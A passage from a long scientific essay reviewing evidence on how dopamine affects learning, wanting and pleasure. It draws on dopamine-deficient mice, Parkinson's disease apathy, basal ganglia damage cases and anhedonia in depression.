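Wise and Jordan take their main evidence from a strain of mice that Zhou and Palmiter (1995) describe in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*. Neurons use the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase to produce L-dopa, then use a different enzyme to turn L-dopa into dopamine. Some neurons then convert the dopamine into noradrenaline, another signalling chemical, so deleting the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase everywhere would remove both chemicals. Zhou and Palmiter inactivated the gene and then restored it only in the cells that make noradrenaline.

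The mice were born in the expected numbers, but within a few weeks they hardly moved and had stopped feeding. Without treatment they starved, even with tasty food in the cage. Yet the midbrain neurons that should make dopamine looked normal, and so did their connections. L-dopa is the product of the missing enzyme. Within minutes of an L-dopa injection, the mice moved and ate more than ordinary mice, and with continued treatment they grew almost normally.

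Wise and Jordan interpret the starvation as a failure to learn to seek food. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a mouse that starts eating a few minutes after an injection has had little time to learn how. It seems more likely that the mouse already had most of what it needed to feed itself, and that dopamine allowed it to act.

L-dopa wears off in hours, and by 18 to 24 hours after a dose, dopamine in the brain is below 1 per cent of normal. Researchers can therefore train a mouse without dopamine and test it with dopamine, or the reverse. But a mouse without dopamine barely moves, so it cannot show what it has learned. Caffeine gets these mice walking and eating while their dopamine is still missing. It does this by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that acts on some of the same striatal neurons as dopamine. Caffeine is unlikely to imitate the brief bursts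 of dopamine that theorists treat as a teaching signal.

Cannon and Palmiter reported in 2003 that these mice still prefer sweet solutions, including saccharin, which has no calories. This agrees with the rats' facial reactions. But an animal choosing between two bottles has to approach and drink, so the test measures more than pleasure. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms*, a 2016 review, found no clear pattern in studies that damaged dopamine neurons in rodents and then offered the animals sugar water or plain water. The studies differed in whether they withheld food and water beforehand and in whether they offered the bottles for an hour or a whole day.

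### Learning that shows only when dopamine returns

In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tested whether mice trained without dopamine would do well as soon as they got it back. (Siobhan Robinson, the lead author, is not one of the two Robinsons who worked with Berridge.) They used a T-shaped maze with food in only one arm. Mice that trained on L-dopa performed like ordinary mice. Mice that trained on caffeine, with no dopamine, chose arms at random. When they entered the right one, they ate all the food, but they took about three times as long to reach it as mice on L-dopa.

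The caffeine group had shown no sign of learning before the researchers gave them L-dopa. On the first day with L-dopa, the mice favoured the arm with the food. They had learned where it was without dopamine but had not used that knowledge.

*Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) reports a similar result with a drug reward. The researchers used a box with two compartments that differed in wall colour, floor texture and scent (clove or ginger). On each of three days, a mouse spent 25 minutes in one compartment after an injection of salt water and 25 minutes in the other after morphine. During these sessions the mouse had no caffeine, and its dopamine was below 1 per cent of normal. Before and after the training, the researchers gave the mouse caffeine, let it roam the whole box and measured how long it spent in each compartment.

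| Morphine dose during pairing (mg per kg of body weight) | Drug given for the tests before and after training | Did mice without dopamine during pairing come to prefer the morphine side? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Caffeine | No |
| 5 | Caffeine | Yes, about as much as ordinary mice |
| 10 | Caffeine | Yes, about as much as ordinary mice |
| 2.5 | L-dopa | Yes |

The groups were small, with 8 to 13 mice of each kind at each dose. The most informative comparison is between the two groups that received the lowest dose. Both went through the pairings without dopamine, so if the caffeine group had failed to learn, the L-dopa group should have failed too. But the L-dopa group showed a preference, so the low dose probably left a memory in both groups that was too weak to produce a preference without dopamine.

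The idea of dopamine as a gain on learned benefits accounts for this with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the memory of a high dose has a benefit of 8, the memory of a low dose has a benefit of 4, and crossing the box costs 3. If missing dopamine halves the benefits, the high dose scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the mouse crosses, but the low dose scores 2 − 3 = −1 and it doesn't. Restoring dopamine raises the score for the low dose to 4 − 3 = 1. The memory has the same strength throughout. (The numbers are made up, and the full model would also raise the weight on costs.)

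Hnasko and colleagues thought it unlikely that the mice had developed a substitute for dopamine, because the daily L-dopa restored dopamine for about eight hours at a time, so the brain was never without it for long. Also, no substitute had taken over dopamine's role in feeding or in the burst of running that morphine normally causes. At the highest dose of morphine tested, the mice moved only about 5 per cent as much as ordinary mice.

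The daily L-dopa is another problem, because it restored the mice's dopamine later in the day, which might have helped consolidate memories of training sessions that took place without it. If so, the experiments would show that mice can learn without dopamine present during a reward, but not that they can learn without dopamine altogether. This possibility is difficult to rule out because the mice would die without L-dopa.

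In earlier experiments, however, dopamine blockers sometimes abolished a place preference for morphine, and Wise and Jordan count this as evidence that opioid reward depends on dopamine. Hnasko and colleagues argue that many such blockers make animals dislike the place where they receive them, or disrupt learning generally. They add that in some experiments with brain damage or altered genes, the animals may have enjoyed the morphine but been unable to show it. Their own low-dose group would have seemed not to find morphine rewarding if it had been tested only on caffeine.

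### Where learning fails

The same laboratory then found a simple task that mice could not learn without dopamine. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006), ten dopamine-deficient mice first learned, while on L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers produced a food pellet. The rule then changed so that only the lever under a blinking light produced food, and pressing the other one turned everything off for 20 seconds. Five mice trained under the new rule on L-dopa and five on caffeine, for 12 daily 20-minute sessions.

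The L-dopa group learned to favour the lit lever, but the caffeine group did not. When all the mice then received L-dopa for 12 more sessions, the former caffeine group improved gradually, like beginners, rather than starting at the level of trained mice, as would be expected from the maze results. They improved faster than the original L-dopa group had, so Robinson and colleagues leave open the possibility that these mice had learned something during the caffeine sessions.

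It is unclear whether the missing dopamine prevented this learning directly. Mice on L-dopa collected each pellet within about five seconds of pressing the lever. Mice on caffeine roamed around the chamber before finding the pellet, and this delay grew over the sessions. After a long delay, an animal has little chance of connecting the press with the food, even if its brain can learn such connections. Reduced wanting could therefore have spoiled the training. This could not happen in the morphine experiment, because the experimenter delivered the drug and kept the mouse in the right compartment. In the maze, even a slow mouse was still in the correct arm when it ate.

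To find out where dopamine was needed, the researchers used a virus to restore dopamine production mainly in the neurons that supply the dorsal striatum. This was enough to restore both normal lever learning and effort. The treated mice pressed as much as ordinary mice, even when six pellets required 300 presses.

The pattern across brain regions was different for cue learning. Darvas, Wunsch and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine dependency for acquisition and performance of Pavlovian conditioned response*, studied mice with about 5 per cent of the normal dopamine in the striatum. Ordinary mice learn to approach when a cue signals food, mostly by going to the place where the food will arrive. The low-dopamine mice were very poor at learning this, and L-dopa improved their learning. In mice with no dopamine at all, restoring it to the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens) let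 them develop the approach response. Restoring it only to the dorsal striatum did not, unless the mice were also trained on a task that required them to interact with the cue to get food.

Darvas and colleagues also took L-dopa away from low-dopamine mice that had already learned the response. To their surprise, the mice kept approaching at the cue, and the response faded only gradually over the following sessions. If the mice needed dopamine simply to perform the response, they should have stopped at once. A weak error signal would explain why these mice learned so badly, but not why the response faded, since it should not weaken an old response as long as the food still arrives.

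The gradual fading looks more like what happened to Wise's rats on pimozide. Perhaps a brain that expects a certain dopamine response to each pellet registers the weaker response as worse than expected, and slowly unlearns the cue even though the food is as good as ever. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to supporting the maintenance claim, that old attachments outlast the signals for a while and then fade with use. But the fading was in a trained movement towards food, and the mice may have liked the food just as much afterwards.

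### Changing what a food is worth

Animals also have to revise how much a familiar reward is worth, and this seems to depend on dopamine much less than learning that something leads to a reward, as the mice described so far had to do. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, trained rats to work for sugar water after only three hours without food. A rat that has never tasted sugar when very hungry doesn't yet know how good it is in that state.

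After 23 hours without food, each rat received an injection of either salt water or flupenthixol, a dopamine blocker, and then free sugar water. For comparison, every rat also had a free tasting after only three hours without food. The next day, with no drug in their system, the rats could work for sugar. They received none during this test, so they had to rely on what they had learned from tasting it.

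Rats that had tasted the sugar when very hungry worked harder for it, and their effort increased about as much if they had tasted it on the dopamine blocker as if they had not. Hunger also made the rats lick faster during the tasting, with or without the drug. The drug did affect other behaviour, because it stopped hungry rats from making extra visits to the place where the sugar arrived. In a separate group of 16 rats, a tone that signalled sugar made them press a lever more, and the same dose prevented this.

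Finding no difference with 16 rats in each drug group is not strong evidence that there was none. A Bayesian analysis put the odds at between three and four to one in favour of no effect. Wassum and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the rats soon after the injection, when the blockade may have been incomplete. But their result agrees with earlier experiments by other groups, in which rats with long-lasting dopamine depletion still cut back their lever pressing when a food lost its value.

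The same team had previously found that upward revisions of value depend on opioid receptors in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. So the revision appears to use a reward signal carried by opioids instead of dopamine.

Wassum and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Flagel and colleagues gave rats the dopamine blocker flupenthixol during a week of cue training. The drugged rats made fewer approaches to the place where food arrived. When the drug was gone, they went there at the cue, so they had learned the connection between the cue and food. The difference from Darvas's mice might come from how much dopamine signalling remained, since a blocker can leave some of it working.

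### Remaining reward signals and the predictions

None of these animals had lost all reward signalling, because the brain evidently has other ways to register that something was good. Morphine acts directly on opioid receptors, so in the place-preference experiment it produced a strong reward signal without dopamine. Cocaine also seems able to act as a reward without dopamine. It blocks the transporters that clear away dopamine and serotonin, another signalling chemical. Mice that lack only the serotonin transporter still come to prefer a place where they received cocaine, but mice that lack both transporters do not. *Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference by Dopamine-Deficient Mice Is Mediated by Serotonin* reports that dopamine-deficient mice also develop the preference, and attributes it to serotonin.

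Caffeine is only a limited concern. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their dose might have disturbed learning, perhaps by making the mice explore more or feel anxious. That could help to explain the failure with the levers, but the mice in the maze learned where the food was despite the caffeine. Caffeine also can't explain the success with morphine, since the mice had none during the pairings.

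The rewards in these studies were food, sugar and drugs, and the animals usually learned about them over days or weeks. The results therefore concern stored preferences, not values in the human sense.

Low gain on benefits explains the most of any fault in the prediction table. It predicts mice that know where the food is but don't go to it, a weak preference that appears when L-dopa returns, and starving animals that eat within minutes of an injection. It can also account for some of the damage to learning, because an animal that acts slowly or with little effort gets worse experience to learn from.

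A weak error signal fits the poor cue learning and perhaps the failure with the levers. It does not fit the results from the maze, the morphine compartments or the new dislike of a taste, unless those kinds of learning use an error signal that dopamine does not carry. The same three results rule out a complete stop to updating. The decline of Wise's rats and the slow fading of the cue response match the pattern expected if reward read as zero, but animals for which sugar and morphine registered as nothing would not lick their lips at sugar or return to the place where they had received morphine.

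If the fault removes on-the-spot valuation, hunger should no longer make sugar more attractive. In Wassum's rats, hunger still had this effect, as measured by their licking and by how hard they worked the next day. Only the extra approaches to the sugar disappeared.

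## Parkinson's disease and other losses of drive in people

Parkinson's disease slowly kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which makes it the nearest common human counterpart to the dopamine-deficient mice. The comparison is loose, because patients keep some of their dopamine and most take L-dopa or a similar drug to make up for the rest. Unlike the mice, though, patients can say what they want and what they miss.

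### An uneven loss

Parkinson's disease first kills mainly the dopamine neurons that run from the substantia nigra to the dorsolateral striatum, a region important for movement. The damage later reaches the neurons that supply the ventral striatum, which has more to do with motivation (Foerde, Braun and colleagues, 2014, *Motivational modes and learning in Parkinson's disease*). In 1988 Kish, Shannak and Hornykiewicz measured dopamine in the brains of patients who had died with the disease. The rear of the putamen, part of the dorsal striatum, had less than 1 per cent of the normal amount, but the neighbouring caudate had lost significantly less. A patient can therefore be as short of dopamine as Berridge's rats in one region and still have a useful supply close by. The disease also disrupts acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin, so not every change in a patient's motivation comes from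 the loss of dopamine.

Around 30 to 40 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease develop apathy, according to a 2025 review by Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson’s disease through a value-based decision-making lens*. Apathy can appear at any stage, sometimes before any trouble with movement. A patient who is only slow takes a long time to make tea, whereas an apathetic patient may never start. Treatments that improve apathetic patients' movement but do little for their apathy fail to improve their quality of life.

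Apathy also differs from depression, although both can involve a loss of interest. Depressed people typically feel sad, guilty or hopeless, while apathetic people may feel none of these. Among the 39 patients tested in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease* (Le Heron, Plant and colleagues, 2018), those with apathy had higher total scores on a depression questionnaire (17 against 11), but not significantly higher scores on its items about low mood (5.3 against 4.4). But in a survey described in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists believed that disorders of drive were distinct from depression.

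### Learning from feedback and using what was learned

Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) taught patients about pairs of Japanese characters by trial and error. In the easiest pair, one character was the correct choice 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Patients could master this pair by learning either that the first character was good or that the second was bad. To find out which they had learned, the researchers later mixed characters from different pairs and gave no feedback. Patients on medication were better at choosing the good character, and patients off medication were better at avoiding the bad one.

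This looks like damage to one side of an error signal. When dopamine is low, good news produces only a weak rise, but bad news still registers. Medication may do the reverse by filling in the dips that follow bad news. As with the café's pastries, this imbalance could gradually lower stored values in people who live with low dopamine for years before their diagnosis. An experiment with abstract characters can't show that it does.

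However, *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* points out that patients on and off medication performed alike during the training and differed only in the later test. Perhaps the drug had changed how they chose and not what they learned. Shiner and colleagues (2012) separated the two by varying medication at each stage. Medication during learning made no difference, but patients who were on it at the test chose correctly more often than those who were off it. Like the mice in the T-maze, the patients seem to have had knowledge that they could not fully use without dopamine.

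Other experiments had different results. In Vo, Hiebert and colleagues (2014), *Dopaminergic medication impairs feedback-based stimulus-response learning but not response selection*, medication impaired learning but not choosing. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease*, tested 18 patients in all four combinations of on or off medication during learning and on or off during a test a day later. They did not reproduce Frank's pattern, but patients who had learned off medication became less accurate over the following day, so dopamine around the time of learning may help a new memory last. That is a reason to take seriously the worry that daily L-dopa rescued the memories of the dopamine-deficient mice.

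Part of the conflict may come from the dose. Doctors usually adjust it to treat movement, which depends on the badly depleted dorsal striatum. The same dose may be too much for the ventral striatum, which still has plenty of its own dopamine. If so, patients "on medication" have a repaired signal in one region and a distorted one in another, and the balance shifts as the disease advances.

The difficulty with learning from feedback is better established than the effect of the drug on it. Shohamy (2004) concluded that this learning needs the circuits between cortex and striatum that Parkinson's disease damages. In a task used by Foerde and colleagues, the difficulty depended on how soon the feedback came. People saw one of four butterflies and guessed which of two flowers went with it. Each butterfly went with one flower 83 per cent of the time. Patients learned poorly when the word "correct"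 or "incorrect" appeared one second after the guess, but normally when it appeared after seven seconds. The slower version seems to rely on the hippocampus, a structure important for memory of events. A person who has lost much of their dopamine therefore has at least one other way to learn which choice turns out well. This is weak evidence that such a person could still acquire new values, because learning which flower goes with a butterfly is very different from coming to care about something.

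In *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease apathy*, Gilmour, Mackenzie and colleagues (2024) gave 53 Parkinson's patients, some of them apathetic, and 22 healthy people a game with four options whose payoffs kept drifting, so players had to keep track of the best one. Patients without apathy did as well as the healthy players. Apathetic patients chose the best option less often, and the worse a patient did, the more severe their apathy tended to be. Scores in the game accounted for about a fifth of the variation in apathy (a correlation of −0.46). The apathetic patients also switched options more often, which one would not expect if they were acting out of habit.

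A computer model that Gilmour and colleagues fitted to the choices indicated that the apathetic patients were indifferent to what they had learned about each option. But what people have learned is estimated from the same choices the model is meant to explain, so it can't cleanly separate a failure to learn from a failure to use what was learned. Someone might also pass over the best option to find out more about the others. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration* compared 34 patients who had taken their L-dopa with 34 who were due for their next dose. The depleted patients did more directed exploration, meaning they chose options in order to learn about them. They gave up some reward to do this, and a count of winnings would not distinguish that from not caring about reward.

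### How much effort a reward is worth

In each session, Le Heron's 39 patients, 21 of them apathetic, considered 180 offers of money for squeezing a handle. A cartoon tree showed between 1 and 15 apples, each worth a penny, and a bar on its trunk showed how hard the patient would have to squeeze, from 10 to 80 per cent of their maximum. Patients who refused had to wait as long as the squeeze would have taken, so refusing saved effort but no time. Everyone did the task once on their usual medication and once after going without it since the night before.

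On medication, apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than other patients and 15 points fewer than healthy people. Medication raised acceptance by 6 points on average, although some patients accepted more without it. Apathy and lack of medication reduced acceptance of different offers, which suggests that apathy is not simply a shortage of dopamine. Apathetic patients mostly turned down small rewards, even when these were easy to get. When the reward was large enough, they agreed to a hard squeeze as readily as anyone. Patients off medication mostly turned down offers that combined a large reward with a lot of effort, whether or not they were apathetic.

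Medication has the effect that the gain account predicts. As with the home-cooked meal and the crackers, low dopamine most reduces people's willingness to choose options with large benefits and large costs, such as squeezing very hard for 15 apples.

Apathy needs some other explanation. Slowness won't do, because the severity of patients' movement problems did not predict how many offers they accepted, and apathetic patients squeezed as hard as the others once they had agreed to. Nor will sadness. Patients with more low mood accepted 76 per cent of offers and those with less accepted 75 per cent. It also seems wrong to say that the apathetic patients no longer cared about money, since a person who didn't care would refuse 15 apples as readily as one. They behaved more as if a reward had to be larger before it was worth bothering with. (Most people accept nearly all the best offers, though,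 so the task could easily miss a slight loss of interest in them.)

Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, used a similar task with 62 patients, half of whom also had major depression. They compared them with 34 depressed people who did not have Parkinson's disease and 29 healthy people. Their model gives each offer a score:

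score = bias + reward sensitivity × reward − effort sensitivity × effort

A higher score means a higher chance of accepting an offer, and the bias is a person's general readiness to accept. Patients with both conditions had lower reward sensitivity than every other group, but effort sensitivity did not differ between groups. Compared with these patients, the odds of accepting an offer were about 18 times as high for healthy people (95 per cent interval 4 to 83) and about five times as high for patients with Parkinson's disease alone (1.3 to 20). Both estimates are rough, as the wide intervals show.

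This pattern differs from the one in apathy, although both papers describe it as a weaker incentive from reward. Suppose the bias is 0, a hard squeeze takes 2 points off the score, and the four reward sizes add 1 to 4 points. Under the model's rule for turning scores into probabilities, halving reward sensitivity cuts the chance of accepting the smallest reward from 27 to 18 per cent, and the largest from 88 to 50 per cent. So in depression with Parkinson's disease, acceptance falls most for large rewards, whereas in apathy it fell most for small ones.

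Medication raised reward sensitivity in patients without depression by 0.29 on the model's scale (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.39). In the depressed patients the change was 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), and in the raw data they accepted fewer offers on medication than off it. Adjusting for antidepressants did not change the main result. Costello and colleagues conclude that the depressed patients may need treatment that acts on something other than dopamine.

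There are reasons not to rule out dopamine yet. In a 2025 review, Le Heron and colleagues point out that a dose chosen for movement may not repair the pathways that matter for motivation, and they suggest also testing patients above their usual dose. The "off" condition is also mild. In the 2018 experiment, about 18 hours without pills worsened patients' movement scores by only a quarter. However, Le Heron and colleagues also note that drugs that raise acetylcholine can substantially relieve apathy, so a shortage of dopamine is unlikely to be the only cause.

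Pupils widen when more money is on offer, so researchers can measure people's response to reward without asking them to decide anything. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues found that among 40 patients, those whose pupils responded less to larger sums had worse apathy. In the 30 patients tested both on and off medication, the response was weaker off it. People can't easily control their pupils, so apathetic patients seem to react less to the prospect of a reward and are not just reluctant to work for it.

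But low dopamine does not reduce every response to money. In Grogan, Sandhu and colleagues (2020), *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour*, 26 patients looked towards a light as it came on. In some trials they won 10p only if they were quick, and in others they got 10p whatever they did. On medication, their eyes moved faster when the money depended on their speed. Off medication, their eyes moved faster for the guaranteed money, even though speed earned them nothing extra. That second result was borderline on its own.

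All of these tasks used small sums, and Le Heron's patients received a fixed £10 however many apples they picked. Someone who won't squeeze a handle for a penny may still make an effort for something that matters more to them, such as getting up at night to care for a sick grandchild.

### Pleasure

Even apathetic patients give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, which suggests that pleasure in sweet tastes survives. However, Costello and colleagues cite a figure of 46 per cent for anhedonia in Parkinson's disease, which seems hard to reconcile with those ratings.

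The questionnaires are probably part of the reason. Costello and colleagues used a standard set of four anhedonia items from a depression inventory, covering loss of pleasure, interest, energy and interest in sex. Only the first is about pleasure itself, and a person could score highly on the other three while still enjoying rewards. Asking someone whether they still enjoy gardening also gets an unclear answer if they haven't gardened for a year.

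The findings on sugar don't show that all pleasures survive, though. People are born liking sweetness, while enjoying a string quartet may depend on the cortex and on learning in ways that liking sweetness does not. Many patients also lose much of their sense of smell, which makes food duller for reasons that have little to do with reward.

### People who act when someone asks them to

Damage to the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, can cause a far more complete loss of drive than Parkinson's disease usually does. The French neurologists Laplane and Dubois described patients with such damage on both sides of the brain, from causes such as strokes or carbon monoxide poisoning, who might do nothing all day if nobody disturbed them. Some said their minds were blank. Yet they could do things when asked, often competently, and their intelligence was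 largely intact. Laplane and Dubois called this an auto-activation deficit.

These patients act on request, which shows that they can still plan and move. It is weaker evidence that they still have goals of their own, because a request gives them a goal as well as a prompt to act. A man who gets dressed when his wife asks may already have wanted to get dressed, or he may just be doing what she wants.

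*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared 13 patients with this condition and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease on two tasks. In one, the experimenter told people how hard to squeeze a handle. In the other, people could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they chose to squeeze. The patients with basal ganglia damage adjusted their grip to instructions as well as the others did. The sums on offer also changed how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of the slight sweating that comes with arousal, and this response did not differ between the two groups. But when the patients with basal ganglia damage chose the force themselves, they did not squeeze harder for more money.

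These patients still sweated slightly more when the sum was larger, which suggests that the money still mattered to them. Their brains probably still evaluated the reward, but the evaluation no longer reached their muscles, which is the explanation Schmidt and colleagues favour. However, sweating is a crude sign of this, because a person can be aroused by something without holding it as a goal.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes damaged the globus pallidus, an output station of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He had been exuberant and sociable but became withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".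 He wasn't depressed, and his movements and intelligence were normal.

The researchers had KD play a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green, and he earned the most by moving his eyes just as it turned green. To do well, he had to start before the green light and risk a 10p fine. Healthy men made 42 per cent of their eye movements early, compared with 8 per cent for KD. In a second task, healthy men moved their eyes about 13 milliseconds faster to the side that paid than to the side that didn't (206 against 219), but KD was equally fast to both. An hour after his first dose of L-dopa, he was 27 milliseconds faster to the side that paid. After several months the doctors stopped the drug for four weeks, and the difference was no longer significant. It returned when he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. KD was moderately better on L-dopa and much better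 on ropinirole. He talked more freely, took an interest in what was happening around him, and found a job.

Ropinirole probably let KD's old goals move him again rather than giving him new ones. This is the simpler explanation, since he had worked and seen people before his strokes. However, he knew when he was taking the drugs, and time may also have helped. The reversal off medication suggests that time didn't cause the improvement in his eye movements, but it doesn't settle whether time helped him work again. His recovery also doesn't mean that every case of apathy will respond in this way. Scans showed that his dopamine supply to the striatum was largely intact, and trials of similar drugs in Parkinson's disease have had mixed results.

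KD knew that he had changed but seemed to show little concern about it. This is some evidence that he no longer valued his work and his friends, since one might expect him to mind losing them if he did. But minding is a reaction to something going badly, and it may need some of the same machinery that had stopped working. A patient who grieves for a lost interest almost certainly still values it, but a lack of grief doesn't show that the value is gone, because the patient may have lost only the capacity to be upset.

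In 1977, two doctors, Belmaker and Wald, reported their own reactions to a 5 mg injection of haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Within about ten minutes their thinking and movement slowed, and they complained of a "paralysis of volition". They felt unable to read, use the telephone or do household chores on their own initiative, but could do so if someone required it. They were not sleepy or indifferent. Both felt severe anxiety and inner restlessness, and neither could work for more than a day.

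Ten minutes is far too short for stored values to fade through disappointing experience, so something must have come between the doctors' values and their actions. Their complaint also makes little sense unless they still wanted to do what they could not start. If a strict constitution claim were true, a large cut in reward signals should have reduced some of that wanting, and they should have minded less. This evidence is limited, because there were only two doctors, they knew what they had taken, and the drug blocks some dopamine receptors much more than others. Their distress also suggests that plenty of negative signals were still getting through.

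### Waking after decades

An epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, a brain inflammation that often damaged the substantia nigra, spread around the world from about 1916 until the late 1920s. Many survivors later developed severe parkinsonism, and some hardly moved or spoke for decades. In *Awakenings* (1973), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes what happened when he gave L-dopa to such patients in a New York hospital in 1969.

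One of them, whom he calls Rose R., had fallen ill in 1926 at 21. On L-dopa she became lively, sang songs from the 1920s and talked about the people and events of that time as if they were current. She told Sacks that she knew it was 1969 but felt as though it were 1926. This roughly fits learning theory, which predicts that if updating stops altogether, old values stay, including those that are out of date. The improvement lasted only weeks, and further L-dopa did not bring it back.

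Sacks's patient Leonard L. is a less startling case but better evidence. Before he had any L-dopa, he could barely move, but he read constantly, ran the hospital's library and wrote book reviews for its magazine by pointing to letters on a board. Someone who saw only his posture would have guessed that nothing interested him. L-dopa can't have created his love of books, because he was already acting on it before he took the drug.

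Sacks wrote literary case histories about remarkable people, and he had no comparison group. His patients had also kept their other reward signals, and some may have had more dopamine left than their stillness suggested. Several patients on L-dopa, including Leonard L., later developed frantic urges they had not shown before, as some people with Parkinson's disease do on dopamine drugs today. A drive that appears after treatment is therefore evidence of a surviving goal only if it matches something the person cared about earlier.

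### What patients say they value

Researchers have asked people with Parkinson's disease what matters in their lives far less often than they have measured what those people will squeeze a handle to get. Foerde and colleagues came a little closer to asking what matters when they gave 42 patients and 53 healthy people a questionnaire of 30 statements. Some statements were about getting going, such as already having the next task in mind when finishing one, and others were about getting things right, such as often criticising one's own work and other people's. The researchers thought that a disease of movement might weaken the urge to get going, but patients scored as high as healthy people on those statements. They scored lower on getting things right. Among those who also did the butterfly task, people with lower scores on getting things right tended to learn less well from feedback.

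These patients still described themselves as people who like to get on with things. They may still have had that motive but been less physically able to act on it, or they may have been describing themselves as they remembered being. We can't tell which from a questionnaire. Foerde and colleagues had also excluded anyone with signs of depression, and the two scales measure how people pursue goals, not which goals they have.

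Researchers have asked about values more directly only in the area of religion. McNamara, Durso and Brown reported in 2006 that patients with Parkinson's disease scored lower on a questionnaire about religious belief and practice than healthy people of a similar age. Later work from McNamara's group suggested that religious ideas come to patients' minds less readily, which does not mean that patients stop believing. But Giaquinto and colleagues found no such reduction when they surveyed Italian outpatients in 2011.

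The samples were small, and even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because church attendance falls when people have trouble walking and private prayer takes concentration. Comparing patients with other people at a single point in time also can't show that anyone's faith has changed. A real change in faith would not by itself point to reward signalling as the cause, because the loss of dopamine is uneven and other brain chemicals are involved.

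A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers have repeatedly tested the same patients on and off medication to measure how willing they are to squeeze a grip for small amounts of money. In the same sessions, they could ask patients to rank what they care about most, and whether they would want a treatment that changed the ranking. If family, faith or honest work kept its place while the willingness to squeeze rose and fell, that would be direct evidence that these values do not depend on current dopamine levels. It would not show whether the values last over years.

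## Anhedonia and depression

Psychologists have asked depressed people what their goals are and how much each one matters to them. Researchers have rarely asked this of people with Parkinson's disease. To interpret the depressed people's answers, we need to know what depression does to reward signalling. The usual word for these effects, anhedonia, covers several different faults.

Suppose a woman who loved concerts has stopped going to them. She may no longer enjoy the music. She may still enjoy it but not look forward to it, or look forward to it but not enough to get dressed and catch the bus. She might even go, enjoy the evening and be no keener to go again, because she learned nothing from the pleasure. She could answer yes in every case if a doctor asked whether she had lost interest in things she used to enjoy.

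### Pleasure when the reward arrives

Researchers often use sugar to test pleasure in depressed people, as they do in rats. Volunteers hold a solution in their mouths for about five seconds, spit it out and rate how pleasant it was. A review, *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, reports that depressed patients like sugar as much as healthy people do and tend to rate very sweet solutions as more pleasant. In *Hedonic and disgust taste perception in borderline personality disorder and depression*, 29 depressed women did not differ significantly from 27 healthy women in their ratings of juice, water and bitter quinine.

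*Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* (2024) pooled four studies with 222 people. Depressed people rated sugar about half a standard deviation less pleasant than healthy people did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval ran from 1.11 standard deviations lower to 0.05 higher, which is compatible with anything from no loss of pleasure to a severe loss, and results varied considerably between the studies. Reduced sensitivity to sweetness may explain part of the difference. In *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* (2023), 30 people with high anhedonia needed a stronger solution to detect sweetness than 31 people with low anhedonia did.

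In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) conclude from studies of everyday events as well as tastes that depression leaves pleasure in the moment relatively intact. If so, the concert-goer might enjoy the music if a friend took her.

### Looking forward and making an effort

Depressed people seem to look forward to things less. MacLeod and Salaminiou reported in 2001 that they expect less happiness than other people do from good things that might happen to them, and Hallford and Sharma found in 2019 that they get less pleasure from thinking about such events. According to *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors*, the frontal cortex and striatum respond weakly while depressed people wait for either a gain or a loss. The fault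 may therefore not be specific to reward.

The best-known test of effort comes from Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, who first tried it on 61 students. People choose repeatedly between an easy task and a hard one. *When effort pays off* (2025) describes the easy task as 30 button presses with the index finger, and the hard one as 100 with the little finger of the weaker hand. The easy task pays $1.00 and the hard one between $1.24 and $4.30, but a person who finishes has a 12, 50 or 88 per cent chance of getting the money (*Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients*). People know the odds before they choose. At the top rate, the hard task is worth an extra $2.90 on average when the chance is 88 per cent, but only about 40 cents when it is 12 per cent, so it makes sense to save effort for large, likely payments.

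In *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder*, Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012) found that depressed people chose the hard task less often than healthy people and made less use of the size and probability of the reward when choosing. Patients whose current episode had lasted longer tended to do worse. This is roughly what the maintenance claim predicts, since a long episode gives stored values more time to fade. But people with more severe depression may also have longer episodes, and comparing different patients can't show that anyone's willingness to work fell over time.

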